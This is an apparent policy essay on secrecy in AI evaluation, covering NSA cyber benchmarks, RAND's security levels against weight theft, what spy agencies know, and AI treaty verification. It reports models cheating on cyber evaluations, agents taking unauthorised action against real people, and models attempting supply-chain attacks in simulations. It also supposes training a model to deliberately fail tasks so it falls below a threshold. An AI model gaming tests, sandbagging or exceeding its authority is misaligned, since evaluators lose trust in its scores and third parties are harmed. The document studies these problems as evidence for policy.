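The restriction on a developer's own staff may do the most practical harm. Suppose the NSA finds that a model can break into a type of industrial controller. The engineer who could train the model to refuse to help with such attacks may lack clearance and hear only that the model has a problem with industrial equipment. Hickok points out that many security staff at companies running critical infrastructure will not know the results either, though they would have to defend the controllers.

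Officials also lack information about the models they test. A developer has the model's training records and results from months of internal tests, while the government may get 30 days with the finished model. Officials can ask about training data and internal safety tests, but in a voluntary scheme they depend on the developer's cooperation.

### Does the test need to be secret?

Hickok criticizes the order but accepts the main reason for classifying the benchmark. If the NSA published its tasks, a foreign intelligence service could work out which kinds of attack American testers can detect, then concentrate on the others.

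Developers could exploit a public test too. If they trained a model on the tasks, its score would no longer measure its general ability. If the public threshold for the "covered" label were 60 tasks out of 100, a company that wanted to avoid the label could train its model to fail a few tasks and score 59, while the model kept nearly all its skill at breaking into computers. Spies could also use a very high published score for an unreleased model to decide which company to steal from.

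These are good reasons to hide the tasks, and sometimes a score, but not to withhold how many models officials have tested, how many crossed the threshold, or what broad abilities the test covers. Scale AI, a company that works with CAISI, showed in October how to protect a test without hiding everything about it. Its benchmark contains 600 questions about chemistry knowledge that people could use for good or harm. Scale keeps the questions private so that models cannot learn them, but it published results for about 30 frontier models. They got roughly half the questions right on average, and the best got 67%, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The results also showed that the models usually answered even when they recognised a question as potentially dangerous.

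Hickok, who heads the research group Center for AI and Digital Policy, objects most to the lack of outside checks. The order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. Hickok also sees no way to obtain the criteria or results through freedom of information requests. Agencies that approve medicines or set car safety rules publish at least some of their criteria and keep records that courts, journalists or independent experts can eventually examine. Without such criteria and records, a company whose model the NSA designates cannot easily contest the decision, and nobody can tell whether officials treated its rivals the same way.

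The comparison with medicines has limits, because the details of a cyber test may show an attacker what to do. But Hickok's remedy would not require publishing them. Auditors with clearances could inspect the tasks and report publicly on whether officials applied the threshold consistently. The congressional committees that oversee the NSA can also ask for classified briefings, but their members cannot pass on what they hear to a university researcher who might spot a mistake in the test.

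The five senators were more worried about trade. They warned that customers who expect sudden interruptions from a "black-box" government process might switch to Chinese models. Hickok similarly doubts that many foreign governments would trust the NSA to certify AI systems for their use, and the agency's history with encryption standards gives them a reason to hesitate.

In August, Semafor's columnist defended the secrecy on different grounds, arguing that the government had little to hide yet. He compared AI models to the aeroplanes of the 1920s, which became safe only after decades of accidents, research and regulation. In his view, companies know more about AI safety than officials do, and nobody can yet certify a model as safe. He saw the framework as mainly useful for giving the government a head start on new methods of cyber attack and defence, which it would want to keep private anyway.

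He may have been right about the framework in its first weeks. But if it contained so little, publishing an outline would have done the government almost no harm, and outsiders could have judged its weakness for themselves. By December the argument was also out of date, because officials did have something to hide. OpenAI and Anthropic had brought them cryptographic weaknesses, which the companies had discovered through their own research, not the classified benchmark. Collecting more such material gives the government more to protect, and the Congressional Research Service noted that gathering sensitive model details in federal systems could make those systems a target for attackers.

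### Britain publishes more

Britain's AI Security Institute tests many of the same American models and names them in its reports. Its blog includes cyber evaluations of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks from start to finish. In September it reported that GPT-6 Astra, in simulations, attempted unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. In such an attack, the intruder tampers with software that the target gets from someone else. The institute published further results on cyber ability in December.

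The institute has also published findings that reflect badly on its own work. In July it disclosed that models had cheated in all of its cyber evaluations. It later reported that AI agents in one of its routine tests had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. In October it published what it had learned about why Mythos 5 behaved this way. Outsiders can use such reports to judge how far to trust the institute's scores, but they have no such reports for the NSA's benchmark.

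AI companies publish some of the British institute's findings. Transformer found that OpenAI's safety documents for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities discovered by the institute and none discovered by CAISI. Each company chooses what to include, so CAISI may have found problems that the companies left out.

The institute publishes all this despite close ties to the intelligence world. It works with the NCSC, and the interim director it appointed in September 2025 had been a chief AI officer at GCHQ. This is good evidence that a government can release a model's cyber results while keeping its methods secret. But the institute says only that it shares "many" of its findings, and GCHQ may run separate secret tests. Funding is also part of the reason for the contrast with CAISI. AP put the institute's budget at about eight times CAISI's, while Transformer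 put it at almost six times, with more than three times the staff.

### A report that politics kept back

Governments may withhold AI test results for reasons other than protecting intelligence secrets. In October 2024, outside researchers at a security conference in Virginia took part in a NIST red-teaming exercise, in which they deliberately tried to make AI systems misbehave. NIST never published its study of the exercise. In August 2025, *Wired* cited people familiar with the matter who said the study was one of several AI documents the agency held back for fear of clashing with the incoming Trump administration.

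The participants had attacked the systems themselves and needed no clearances to do so, so an intelligence reason for withholding the study is unlikely. Researchers looking for the study still could not get it, just as if NIST had classified it.

Politics may also explain much of CAISI's silence on American models. Some officials saw the June halt as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain more control over testing, according to the *Wall Street Journal*. Two months earlier, the White House had removed CAISI's new director after four days, partly out of hostility to Anthropic, where the director had been a researcher, Transformer reported. CAISI's continued reports on Chinese models fit this explanation, since an official worried mainly about revealing test methods would have had reason to stop those too.

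## What do civilian researchers know about state attackers, and do the agencies know more?

A company that wants to protect an AI model from theft needs to know what foreign intelligence services can do, but governments classify most of the evidence. Civilian researchers have still written detailed security plans for AI companies, using public incidents, interviews with people who have done intelligence work, and, to a large extent, one another's reports.

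### RAND's five classes of attacker

The best-known plan is RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which covers how to stop someone stealing a model's weights. A thief could run the model without the developer's safeguards or monitoring. The report sorts attacks into five classes of "operational capacity" (OC) by the people, time and money behind them.

| Class | People | Time | Budget, up to | Typical attacker |
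|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise | Days | $1,000 | Hobbyist |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Weeks | $10,000 | Professional hacker working alone |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Months | $1 million | Criminal gang or disgruntled employee |
| OC4 | 100 specialists | A year | $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
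| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | The most capable states, for a handful of top priorities |

Each class has a matching security level, from SL1 to SL5, and each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. SL3 requires two independent layers of security, SL4 requires four and SL5 requires eight. At SL5, a company keeps the weights on a completely isolated network, except when customers are using the model, and protects them as a government would protect Top Secret material. RAND judged this level "currently not possible" and expected companies to need help from the national security community to reach it.

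RAND thinks the leading states can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, and public budgets allow a rough check on whether they could afford to. At the full price of $10 million each, 100 operations would cost $1 billion and occupy 10,000 people. The US Defense Department allocated at least $3.7 billion to cyber operations in 2020, so the United States could afford that. North Korea, which reportedly spends $400 million to $800 million a year, could pay for 40 to 80. But budgets can't confirm that OC5 attackers are "years ahead", and that lead is the main reason they are so hard to stop.

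That description rests partly on testimony. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including six government national security staff. Most of the others worked in AI companies or the security industry. The researchers used these interviews to help list 38 methods of theft, from guessing passwords to armed break-ins. They included a method if they found a public case of it, or if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely. They also accepted a few advanced methods without public evidence because several experts testified that states had used them. This brought secret knowledge into an open report, but readers can't check it. The experts' agreement is also weaker evidence if they all read the same classified document.

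The experts agreed much more closely about criminals and amateurs than about states. They differed most over whether attackers have large stocks of unknown software flaws, and over side-channel attacks, which recover data from a machine's stray signals, such as its radio emissions or power use. Some thought SL3 would keep out every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND reduced the views on each method to a rough average, from 1 (hardly feasible) to 5. A method could therefore score near 3 even if no expert held that view, because half thought it almost impossible and half thought it easy.

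Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top state attacks they knew about had never become public. If so, anyone who judges these attackers by published incidents will underestimate them. The history of cryptography makes it believable that the agencies are several years ahead of civilian researchers, although their longest known lead in that field dates from the 1970s.

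### Protecting ideas, and the highest level

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's scheme to the techniques and know-how that go into building models. Weights fill terabytes of storage and can stay on a few guarded servers, but an employee can give away an important idea in conversation. The report lists 44 methods of theft, 38 of them from the 2024 report. The six additions include coaxing information out of staff and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. The new report copies its definitions of the five attacker classes from the 2024 one, so it adds no evidence that the top class is years ahead.

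Twenty experts contributed to a workshop in May 2025, half of them in writing, and they disagreed about physical defences against state attackers. Some with backgrounds in ordinary cybersecurity doubted that shielded rooms and soundproofing were worth the cost, while those from the intelligence world mostly considered such measures essential against states. The intelligence veterans may have known of attacks that the others had never heard of, or they may have come to think of shielded rooms as normal after spending their careers in them. To help decide between these explanations, a team with security clearances could try to steal a harmless file from two commercial data centres, one shielded and one not, and the government could publish only whether each attempt succeeded.

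The participants also thought even amateurs could feasibly use several methods, such as exploiting exposed passwords, badly configured systems and careless former employees. A company can deal with all of these without secret information. The top level of security is very different and can involve separate suppliers for separate projects, restrictions on travel, and living quarters on site.

No source here describes a company that has reached SL5, the top security level, for either weights or ideas. In *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the speaker warned that AI companies were not on track even to have the option of SL5. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) quotes a former Mossad officer who thought that even people who understood cybersecurity and had read RAND's report underestimated how hard SL5 would be. Another expert told Harris and Harris that SL4 alone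 would take at least 18 months to two years, and that SL5 would almost certainly require new buildings. In 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues still advised companies to start planning early if they might need SL5, because the facilities can take years to build.

### Gladstone's interviews

Jeremie and Edouard Harris run Gladstone AI, a small American firm. According to GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction*, the firm interviewed more than 200 people for an earlier report that the State Department commissioned. For the 2025 report, the Harrises spoke to over 100 specialists, including former special forces soldiers and people who had run hacking operations for states. They concluded that China had almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company, and that state attackers' methods were more advanced than the companies could know.

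Harris and Harris's best evidence came from a November 2024 visit to a data centre worth about $2 billion, with former special forces and intelligence personnel. One former soldier described an attack that could destroy a key component for less than $20,000. The data centre's head of security estimated that repairs would take at least six months. The head of security had no obvious reason to exaggerate the damage, which makes the story more credible than a single anonymous warning. But Harris and Harris removed the details for safety, so readers can't judge whether the attack would work.

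The evidence that China has penetrated every company is weaker. Insiders told the firm that states were regularly stealing model weights, and one researcher recalled colleagues joking that theirs was the leading Chinese AI lab because China was probably spying on all of its work. The joke reflects what the staff feared and doesn't show that any of them had seen a theft. In 2024, RAND counted one known case, or arguably two, in which a leading model had irreversibly leaked, and neither was a known theft by a state.

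Harris and Harris also suspect that some states can steal weights through a data centre's stray signals. The usual view is that these signals carry too little information, although they might reveal a decryption key. Whether weights could be stolen this way depends on how fast the signals leak data. A terabyte of weights is 8 trillion bits, which would take about 250 years to leak at 1,000 bits a second and about three months at a million bits a second. A 256-bit key would leak in less than a second at either speed. An agency may know which speed is realistic, but the passage that seems to give the firm's reasons is blacked out. In the one demonstration they describe, a small model's architecture was reconstructed from the power its hardware used. An architecture takes far less data to describe than the weights do, so the demonstration doesn't show whether weights can be stolen this way.

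They criticise SL5 for ignoring sabotage. The criticism is a fair warning to anyone who treats SL5 as a complete security plan, but RAND limited its study to theft from the start.

### Aschenbrenner on espionage

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published his essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. It persuaded many people in AI that Chinese spies were a serious threat. He argued that leading companies protected their secrets little better than an ordinary start-up would, and that only the government had the experience to keep out a determined state.

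His evidence is a list of public incidents and the opinion of one unnamed security expert, who thought China could probably steal the weights of a human-level AI even after a company's crash effort to protect them. He acknowledges he has no clearance and refers readers to RAND for the details. Several of his incidents also appear in RAND's report, including intrusions at Google and at nuclear power plants. He says a secret software flaw takes seven years to detect, which is close to the 6.9 years in a 2017 RAND study. Harris and Harris, in turn, cite him and use SL5 as their starting point. Because of these overlaps, the three are not independent sources for the warning they share.

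Aschenbrenner predicted that American companies would leak crucial breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026, and outsiders still can't tell whether he was right. Theft could explain why the Chinese model GLM-5.2 roughly matched a six-month-old American one, but so could published research, training on the American models' answers, or good engineering in China.

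He also gives an example that weakens his case for relying on government. Some trading firms successfully keep secrets that an employee could pass to a competitor in an hour. Better habits at AI companies might therefore stop much ordinary espionage, as he accepts, though probably not a top-priority state operation.

### How knowledge reaches outsiders

Outsiders learn about state attackers in six main ways. The grades below rate separately how trustworthy a typical item is and how much of the whole picture it shows.

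| Channel | Trustworthiness | Coverage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked documents | High | Deep but narrow | They age, and the leaker chooses them |
| Court records | High | Very low | They show only thieves whom the government caught and chose to charge |
| Official advisories | Fairly high | Medium | They omit sources and may serve a policy |
| Company threat reports | Fairly high | Medium | They omit attacks that nobody noticed |
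| Former officials | Mixed | Broad | Their knowledge is dated and hard to check |
| Cleared advisers | Potentially high | Broad | They often can't give their reasons |

Leaks are the best source on how agencies work from day to day. RAND cites reports, based on documents from 2013, that American spy agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011. The figure is excellent evidence of what the agencies did that year, but it is too old to be a good guide to what they do in 2026.

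In court, a defendant can challenge the evidence. The best-known criminal case involving AI concerns a Google engineer whose arrest American officials announced in 2024. According to the FAR.AI talk, he walked out with more than 500 documents about chip design. As an insider, he needed no exotic technology. But the cases that outsiders see will tend to involve simple methods, because a prosecutor who had evidence of a new hacking method might drop the case rather than reveal it.

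Officials often state conclusions without giving the evidence. The FBI director has said that China's hacking programme is bigger than those of all other major nations combined, and RAND inferred from one of his remarks that there are more than 175,000 Chinese hackers. Neither claim came with a count that outsiders could check.

Secondhand accounts of what officials said are less reliable. In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner said the NSA's director had told him that Anthropic's Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. According to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026), an editor at *The Economist* then relayed an unnamed official's statement that Warner had misunderstood and that the work was an authorised test of internal network security. Outsiders still don't know how many systems the testers got into.

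Companies see attacks on their own networks, sometimes before any agency does. Kaspersky, a Russian security firm, found that someone had put spyware on its employees' iPhones, and OpenAI has reported that Chinese hackers sent deceptive emails to its staff. Company reports often contain technical details that other companies can use immediately. However, companies have more commercial reason to publicise the attacks they stopped than the ones that succeeded.

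Much of what RAND and Gladstone learned came from current and former officials, who can say which dangers worry them without revealing how an attack works. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, February 2026), which OpenAI published, draws on interviews with senior national security leaders. Such interviews are good evidence of what leaders believe about AI, but weaker evidence of what an adversary can do.

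An adviser who still has a clearance can sometimes prevent a mistake just by telling an author to drop a claim. RAND's acknowledgements include Chris Inglis, a former deputy director of the NSA, and Anne Neuberger, who once ran its cybersecurity work. But an author can't tell whether such advice comes from secret evidence or personal opinion. Governments can also cut off this advice. A declassified memo in the CIA's online reading room warned that reducing the number of outsiders with clearances would make officials more tempted to grant or refuse clearances for political reasons. The memo's main concern was younger people, who could not telephone Henry Kissinger to complain.

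### Ellsberg's warning to Kissinger

Kissinger had received a warning of his own in late 1968, when he was about to enter government. It came from Daniel Ellsberg, who was advising him on Vietnam. Ellsberg had worked as an analyst for RAND and the Pentagon, and he later leaked the Pentagon Papers. Mother Jones' *Daniel Ellsberg on the Limits of Knowledge* (2010) reprints the conversation from Ellsberg's memoir.

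Ellsberg said that Kissinger would soon get fifteen or twenty clearances above Top Secret and would at first be thrilled. Then he would feel like a fool for having written about these subjects without knowing that the information existed. After about two weeks he would get used to having it and start to think that everyone without it was a fool. It would take him two or three years to see that the secret reports were often wrong and left out a great deal.

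By then he would have almost stopped learning from people without clearances. Whenever one of them gave advice, he would wonder whether they would say the same after reading the secret reports. Officials find this question so tiring that they eventually stop listening. They also have to hide what they know, so they think mainly about what impression to leave.

This is one man's recollection, and it concerns war policy rather than engineering. But Ellsberg was criticising a habit he had seen in himself, and officials who work on AI could easily fall into it too. Suppose an official reads a secret report that a Chinese company has found a much cheaper way to train models, and an engineer without a clearance knows that the method fails on large models. If the official discounts the engineer's view because the engineer hasn't read the report, the clearance has made the official's judgement worse.

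### The case for a large agency lead

Many AI safety researchers have ties to the effective altruism (EA) movement. *EA is underestimating intelligence agencies and this is dangerous*, a post on the movement's forum, argues that the movement takes these agencies too lightly. It first notes that outsiders mostly meet the less impressive parts of an agency. Staff leave badly run offices quickly, so much of what outsiders hear comes from former employees of those offices, while people with interesting work and valuable secrets stay.

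This effect could be strong. Suppose an agency has a weak division and an excellent one, each with 1,000 people. If 200 people a year leave the weak division and 40 leave the excellent one, five out of six former employees come from the weak division. An outsider who interviewed former employees at random would get a poor impression of the agency, even though half of it is excellent. According to the post, an agency may also find it useful to look incompetent, and its staff refuse bribes partly because any offer could be a test by their own security officers.

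The argument gives a good reason to distrust anecdotes about lazy officials. It doesn't show that the hidden parts of agencies are excellent, and the author concedes that there is little good data either way. Failures have also exposed some well-guarded parts. The NSA and the CIA both lost secret hacking tools, which shows that they had impressive tools but couldn't protect them.

One reader praised the post, but another disputed its claim that lie detection is wrongly dismissed as inaccurate, pointing out that the paper it cited did not support this. Lie detection was the post's main example of a powerful technology that agencies might already have. A third reader asked why Western agencies would threaten the movement, and thought the agencies ignored it because they were neither very efficient nor very interested in the long term. That reader wanted more members of the movement to take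 national security jobs, which would at least give the movement better information.

The capabilities that agencies have spent decades building are better evidence that they are ahead of civilian researchers. They can intercept communications, recruit spies and tamper with equipment on its way to a customer, and the law protects their staff when they do. A university can't legally practise most of this. Harris and Harris say national security professionals told them about ways to doctor components for spying or sabotage, but the two blacked out the details.

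### The case against

The agencies start from a weaker position on AI itself, because companies build the leading models. Defense One reported that some NSA analysts learned in June 2026 that they would lose access to Mythos 5, after the Trump administration restricted its export. The agency's red teams, which attack its own networks to find weaknesses, had been using Mythos through Anthropic's early-access programme and also lost access. Those teams may have secret methods of their own, but they evidently still found a company's model useful.

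The agencies also lacked the chips to run some of the newest models. The *New York Times* broke the story in May 2026, and The Philadelphia Inquirer also ran the article, as *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026). The CIA, the NSA and other agencies keep classified work on networks cut off from the internet. Those networks had too few of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which the latest versions of ChatGPT needed, so the agencies had trouble using or even testing those versions. The White House approved a secret request for $9 billion, which Congress still had to grant, and moved $800 million from other budgets to get some computing capacity sooner. Even with the money, new classified data centres would take a long time to build.

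The report relied on unnamed current and former officials. The White House dismissed unspecified leaked claims as unverified but did not deny the shortage. There were also ways around the shortage, since Mythos could run on older chips and staff could do some work on ordinary networks at the risk of exposing secrets. OpenAI, which wants the government to buy more computing power, has pointed out that the Los Alamos weapons laboratory ran its o3 model on a government supercomputer. So the shortage affected some parts of the government more than others, and it may have eased since May.

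Still, an agency's trouble running ChatGPT on its secret network is the best public evidence against the idea that an agency secretly has a better model than the companies do. Training a frontier model takes far more computing power than running one, so an agency that struggled to run ChatGPT there is unlikely to have trained a better one on the same network.

The law also bars the NSA and CIA from gathering intelligence inside the United States, so they depend largely on what American developers choose to share. One former researcher told Gladstone that the government didn't really know what was happening in the companies, and that employers tried to crack down on technical staff they suspected of talking to the government. Harris and Harris think China, which faces no such limit, may at times know more about OpenAI's latest work than the US government does, but they have no documented case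 of this.

Secrecy also limits who can look for mistakes, as it did with the NSA's Skipjack cipher before its release. Only a small group of people can criticize a classified study of AI, and Ellsberg's account suggests that the study's readers may ignore everyone else. But AI companies keep secrets too. Aschenbrenner noted in 2024 that the leading ones had stopped publishing their advances and that universities contributed surprisingly little at the frontier. So a university researcher may know less about training AI models than a company engineer, and less about espionage than an NSA analyst.

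### Which side knows more about what

The disagreement is smaller when each subject is considered separately. Agencies are probably better than companies at breaking into systems, tampering with hardware and learning what rivals are doing. Companies probably know more about training models, alignment (making a model act as its developers intend) and interpretability (working out from a model's internal calculations why it behaves as it does).

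| Subject | Who probably knows more | What would change the judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking into computers | Agencies, by a shrinking margin | Proof that company models regularly find ways in that agency experts had missed |
| Hardware tampering and stray signals | Agencies | A well-equipped open laboratory repeats the attacks, or shows that physics rules them out |
| Rivals' plans and thefts | Agencies, by a wide margin | Declassified assessments that turn out worse than public forecasts from the same date |
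| Training frontier models | Companies | Signs of a secret training project, such as very large purchases of chips and electricity |
| Alignment and interpretability | Companies, with some universities and non-profits | Declassified papers that contain important results years before open researchers found them |

The judgement about breaking into computers is the most likely to change soon. Agencies have decades of practice, hidden access to foreign networks and stocks of unpublished flaws. But AI models now find flaws quickly, and companies have the newest models first. If Warner's account of Mythos had been accurate, it would have been strong evidence that a company's model could defeat the government's best defences. After the official's correction, it is unclear whether one could. The government could help answer this by publishing how many of the weaknesses from those tests its own experts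 had already found, without describing any of them. The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found in 2026 also suggest that companies can surprise the agencies in a field they once dominated.

An agency's advantage in studying rivals comes more from access to information than from understanding it. A spy might obtain a Chinese company's training plan, but an analyst who has never trained a large model could misread it. Engineers at AI companies might understand the plan at once but have no lawful way to get it.

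Alignment and interpretability researchers need to run many experiments on a capable model and often need to examine its weights. AI companies can do this every day with their own models. Agencies could catch up by hiring from the companies or studying models with published weights, and outsiders would struggle to detect a secret programme. But agencies have had much less reason to develop this expertise than expertise in cryptography, which their own communications depended on for decades.

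Some practical questions need knowledge from both the agencies and civilians. For example, whether a spy could steal a model's weights through stray signals depends on how much information the best receiver can pick up, which an agency may have measured. It also depends on how the chips move the weights during a calculation, which the developer and the chip maker understand better. If the two groups can't share what they know, each may wrongly conclude that the data centre is safe.

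## Which parts of AI treaty verification depend on secret knowledge?

An AI treaty would make it even harder to combine what different experts know, because many of them would work for rival states. Civilian researchers have nevertheless described in detail how the United States and China could check each other's AI development. Anyone can test some of the checks they propose, but others work only if a state lacks some ability that its intelligence agencies would never disclose.

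*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, contains the most detailed scheme. It covers large-scale computing, meaning thousands of high-end AI chips running for months. A treaty might require safety tests before a company releases a model, or forbid training beyond a certain size. Each side would declare its large data centres and what it used them for. Inspectors would then have to establish that the declarations are true, that the declared work follows the rules, that known data centres ran no large undeclared jobs, and that nobody has a large hidden data centre.

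A violator has to get past only one of these checks and will choose the weakest. If inspectors would catch 95% of false declarations but only 40% of hidden data centres, a violator will hide a data centre, and the chance of detecting the breach is about 40%.

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle be enough on its own. Three use technical equipment, and the other three rely mainly on people.

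### Security features inside the chips

The most direct method uses the AI chips themselves. Many chips already have secure boot, which lets them start only with approved system software. That software would record the chip's work and sign certificates confirming, for example, that a model came from particular code and data. A related feature, Confidential Computing, would let inspectors run agreed tests on a model without being able to copy it.

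This works only if the chip's owner cannot secretly alter it or extract the key that signs the certificates. Inspectors also have to rule out a backdoor added by the designer or manufacturer, since a government could enlist both. The signatures must be secure too, so the weaknesses that AI companies found in internet cryptography in 2026 may matter.

Researchers who publish their work can buy a chip and attack it, and they have often succeeded. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component that had a high security certification. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2024 in security features of this kind made by Intel and its rival AMD.

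Failed attacks on a chip don't prove that it is safe. One expert told Baker and colleagues that the United States has 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, including graduate students, and that only a handful of groups are very good at attacking hardware. The strongest class of attacker in RAND's classification can put 1,000 specialists on a single operation. A state might therefore be able to break a chip that survived every attack American universities tried.

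Inspectors could look for secret changes by stripping sample chips layer by layer and comparing microscope images with the declared design. They would also have to check the design itself, because even a published design can hide a backdoor, as many cryptographers suspect Dual_EC_DRBG does. Finding a flaw late would be expensive, because engineers usually can't repair finished hardware. Replacing 4 million leading AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

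### Network taps and power meters

Separate monitoring devices avoid some of these problems, because engineers can design them purely for security and add them to existing data centres. One such device, a network tap, copies a random sample of the data that chips send one another, and inspectors check whether the sample fits the declared work. Inspectors could not keep all the data, since one tap on a fast connection can fill a one-terabyte drive within seconds.

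The method assumes that the taps capture all the important traffic, that inspectors can read it, and that they can use it to identify the computing work even when the owner has tried to disguise that work. Recognising disguised work is an unsolved problem, but researchers could study it openly. For example, one university team could disguise a computing job while another tried to identify it.

Open research is less able to show that a state could not corrupt the taps. The data centre's owner also has to worry that the taps contain hidden spying equipment. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides agree on a simple public design and take apart a random sample of the taps. But many of the people best able to examine them work for agencies such as the NSA, which might prefer to keep a flaw secret and use it to get into Chinese data centres.

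Analog sensors measure physical quantities such as power use and temperature. Inspectors use the measurements to estimate how much computing a data centre did, then check whether the declared work accounts for all of it. To check that the declared work is real, they also repeat randomly chosen pieces of it on secure computers. For example, a developer hands over snapshots of a model from different points in its training. Inspectors pick two neighbouring snapshots, redo the training between them, and check whether the result roughly matches the later one.

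Checking a state's training records by repeating the training relies on the assumption that the state cannot fake them with fewer resources than the training takes. This is one of the scheme's easiest assumptions to test openly, since a university can train small models and try to fake their records. Researchers have proposed defences against the fakes they thought of, but have run few experiments. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear which defences would be sufficient.

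The power readings have a different weakness. The share of a chip's theoretical capacity that is used can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the task and the software. Suppose inspectors believe that 50% is the most anyone can achieve on a certain task, but a company has secretly reached 60%. The company can finish its declared work in five-sixths of the time the inspectors expect, which leaves a sixth of its computing unaccounted for. If the inspectors instead assume 60% as a precaution, an honest company that manages only 40% appears to be hiding a third of its computing. The inspectors lack commercial knowledge, which an engineer at an AI company is more likely to have than an intelligence officer.

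### Whistleblowers and interviews

People can reveal a breach that equipment misses. Baker and colleagues propose that AI companies regularly send staff to an office that the inspectors control. Every visit would last the same amount of time, so nobody could tell from its length who had reported something. Employees could compare their employer's declarations with what they knew of the work, and the treaty could offer them rewards or asylum.

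This depends on a breach needing many people, at least one of whom is willing to talk. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 for its Gemini models. A state could carefully choose a smaller group and tell each member very little, as the CIA did with most of Crypto AG's staff. A secret project may also need fewer people as AI takes over more of the engineering.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judge that whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to be effective, and point to strong precedents. Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of these methods unclear. They mention that the US financial regulator awarded $600 million to whistleblowers in 2023, but those people were reporting on companies, in a country whose courts could protect them. An engineer who reported on their own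 military laboratory could face prison for treason. Historical research cannot easily settle the disagreement, because historians cannot count the state secrets that never leaked.

To catch people who are hiding something, inspectors interview several employees about the same project and look for contradictions. This fails if all the employees can lie consistently. Psychologists can test how well interviewers catch volunteers lying in a laboratory, but a security service may have spent weeks preparing its staff for interviews. Better lie detectors would help, but Baker and colleagues decline to recommend developing them because governments could easily abuse them.

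### National intelligence

The sixth layer is ordinary spying, which states can use to look for any kind of breach without the other side's cooperation. Relying on it means assuming that their intelligence agencies can see into a rival's most secret projects, and researchers who work from public information have almost no way to test that assumption.

Even so, treaty designers have to guess what intelligence agencies can do. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), estimates that agencies can probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 chips like Nvidia's H100. It describes whether they could find 1,000 chips as "unclear" and says that finding fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. An agency that knew the smallest data centre it could find would be unwise to publish the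 figure, since a rival could then build just below it.

Much depends on this guess. The draft bans any training run that uses more than 10^24 calculations, about a third of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 required. Sixteen H100 chips would take two years to reach that limit. At the same efficiency, a hidden data centre with 1,000 chips, which may be too small for spies to find, could break the treaty's main rule in about 12 days. One with 10,000 could do so in a little over a day. For this reason, MIRI doesn't rely on spies alone. Its draft also requires governments to register every group of more than 16 such chips (16 cost about $500,000) and to track new chips from the factory.

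Spying can also conflict with the technical layers of verification. Baker and colleagues note that better security for AI data centres could make it harder to use hacking for verification. A treaty that required strong protection against theft might therefore block some of the access its members' intelligence agencies had used to check on one another.

### What the scheme's authors know and don't know

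Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every problem they identified. They drew on published research and interviews with 18 experts in fields such as computer security, hardware and AI policy. The paper lists the experts' experience in academia, industry and non-profits, but none in government or intelligence. RAND's study of model theft, by contrast, also drew on government security staff. Several of the security experts Baker and colleagues interviewed said the treaty scenarios differed from the threats they usually considered. Engineers can normally trust somebody, such as the chip's designer or the cloud company, but under a treaty a government could make all of them cooperate against the inspectors.

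The paper lists eleven of the problems that researchers and manufacturers still need to solve for the three technical layers, including designing tamper-proof cases for servers and checking that a finished chip matches its design. As of early 2025, little or no work was being done on most of them. One related family of devices received $4.1 million in research grants in 2024, which is very little by an intelligence agency's standards.

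The same list includes no problems about whistleblowers, interviews or intelligence, though those layers are not necessarily ready. The paper attributes the gap partly to its research being unclassified and partly to its decision to exclude technology that governments could easily abuse. It also calls for expert teams, possibly from intelligence agencies, to attack the technical designs before anyone mass-produces them. Open researchers therefore cannot fully test even the layers they can study.

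### Three other ways to design the checks

Scher and Thiergart rely more on physical access. They also assume that violators will be well-resourced states, and they doubt that existing chips could withstand attacks from such states. But inspectors could start immediately by visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips through their narrow supply chain than hope to discover secret data centres, which makes the treaty depend less on spies.

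Another proposal is to limit the connections between chips. A group of 128 chips could have fast links to one another and a slow link to everything else. The slow link could carry a chatbot's answers but not the much larger updates that chips exchange during a big training run. Inspectors would only need to examine the cables, not the code. However, the limit works only as long as large training runs need that much communication. If a company had secretly found a way to train with much less, inspectors could approve the cables and still miss a breach.

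*Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, bases its proposals on four pessimistic assumptions. It assumes that developers will be able to spread training over many small data centres with little loss, and that better algorithms may quickly make each chip much more useful. It also assumes that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for sensitive work, and that future treaties may have to cover that work. The four assumptions don't include a state having a secret way to defeat the monitoring equipment, so the proposals could work under all four and still fail if a state had one.

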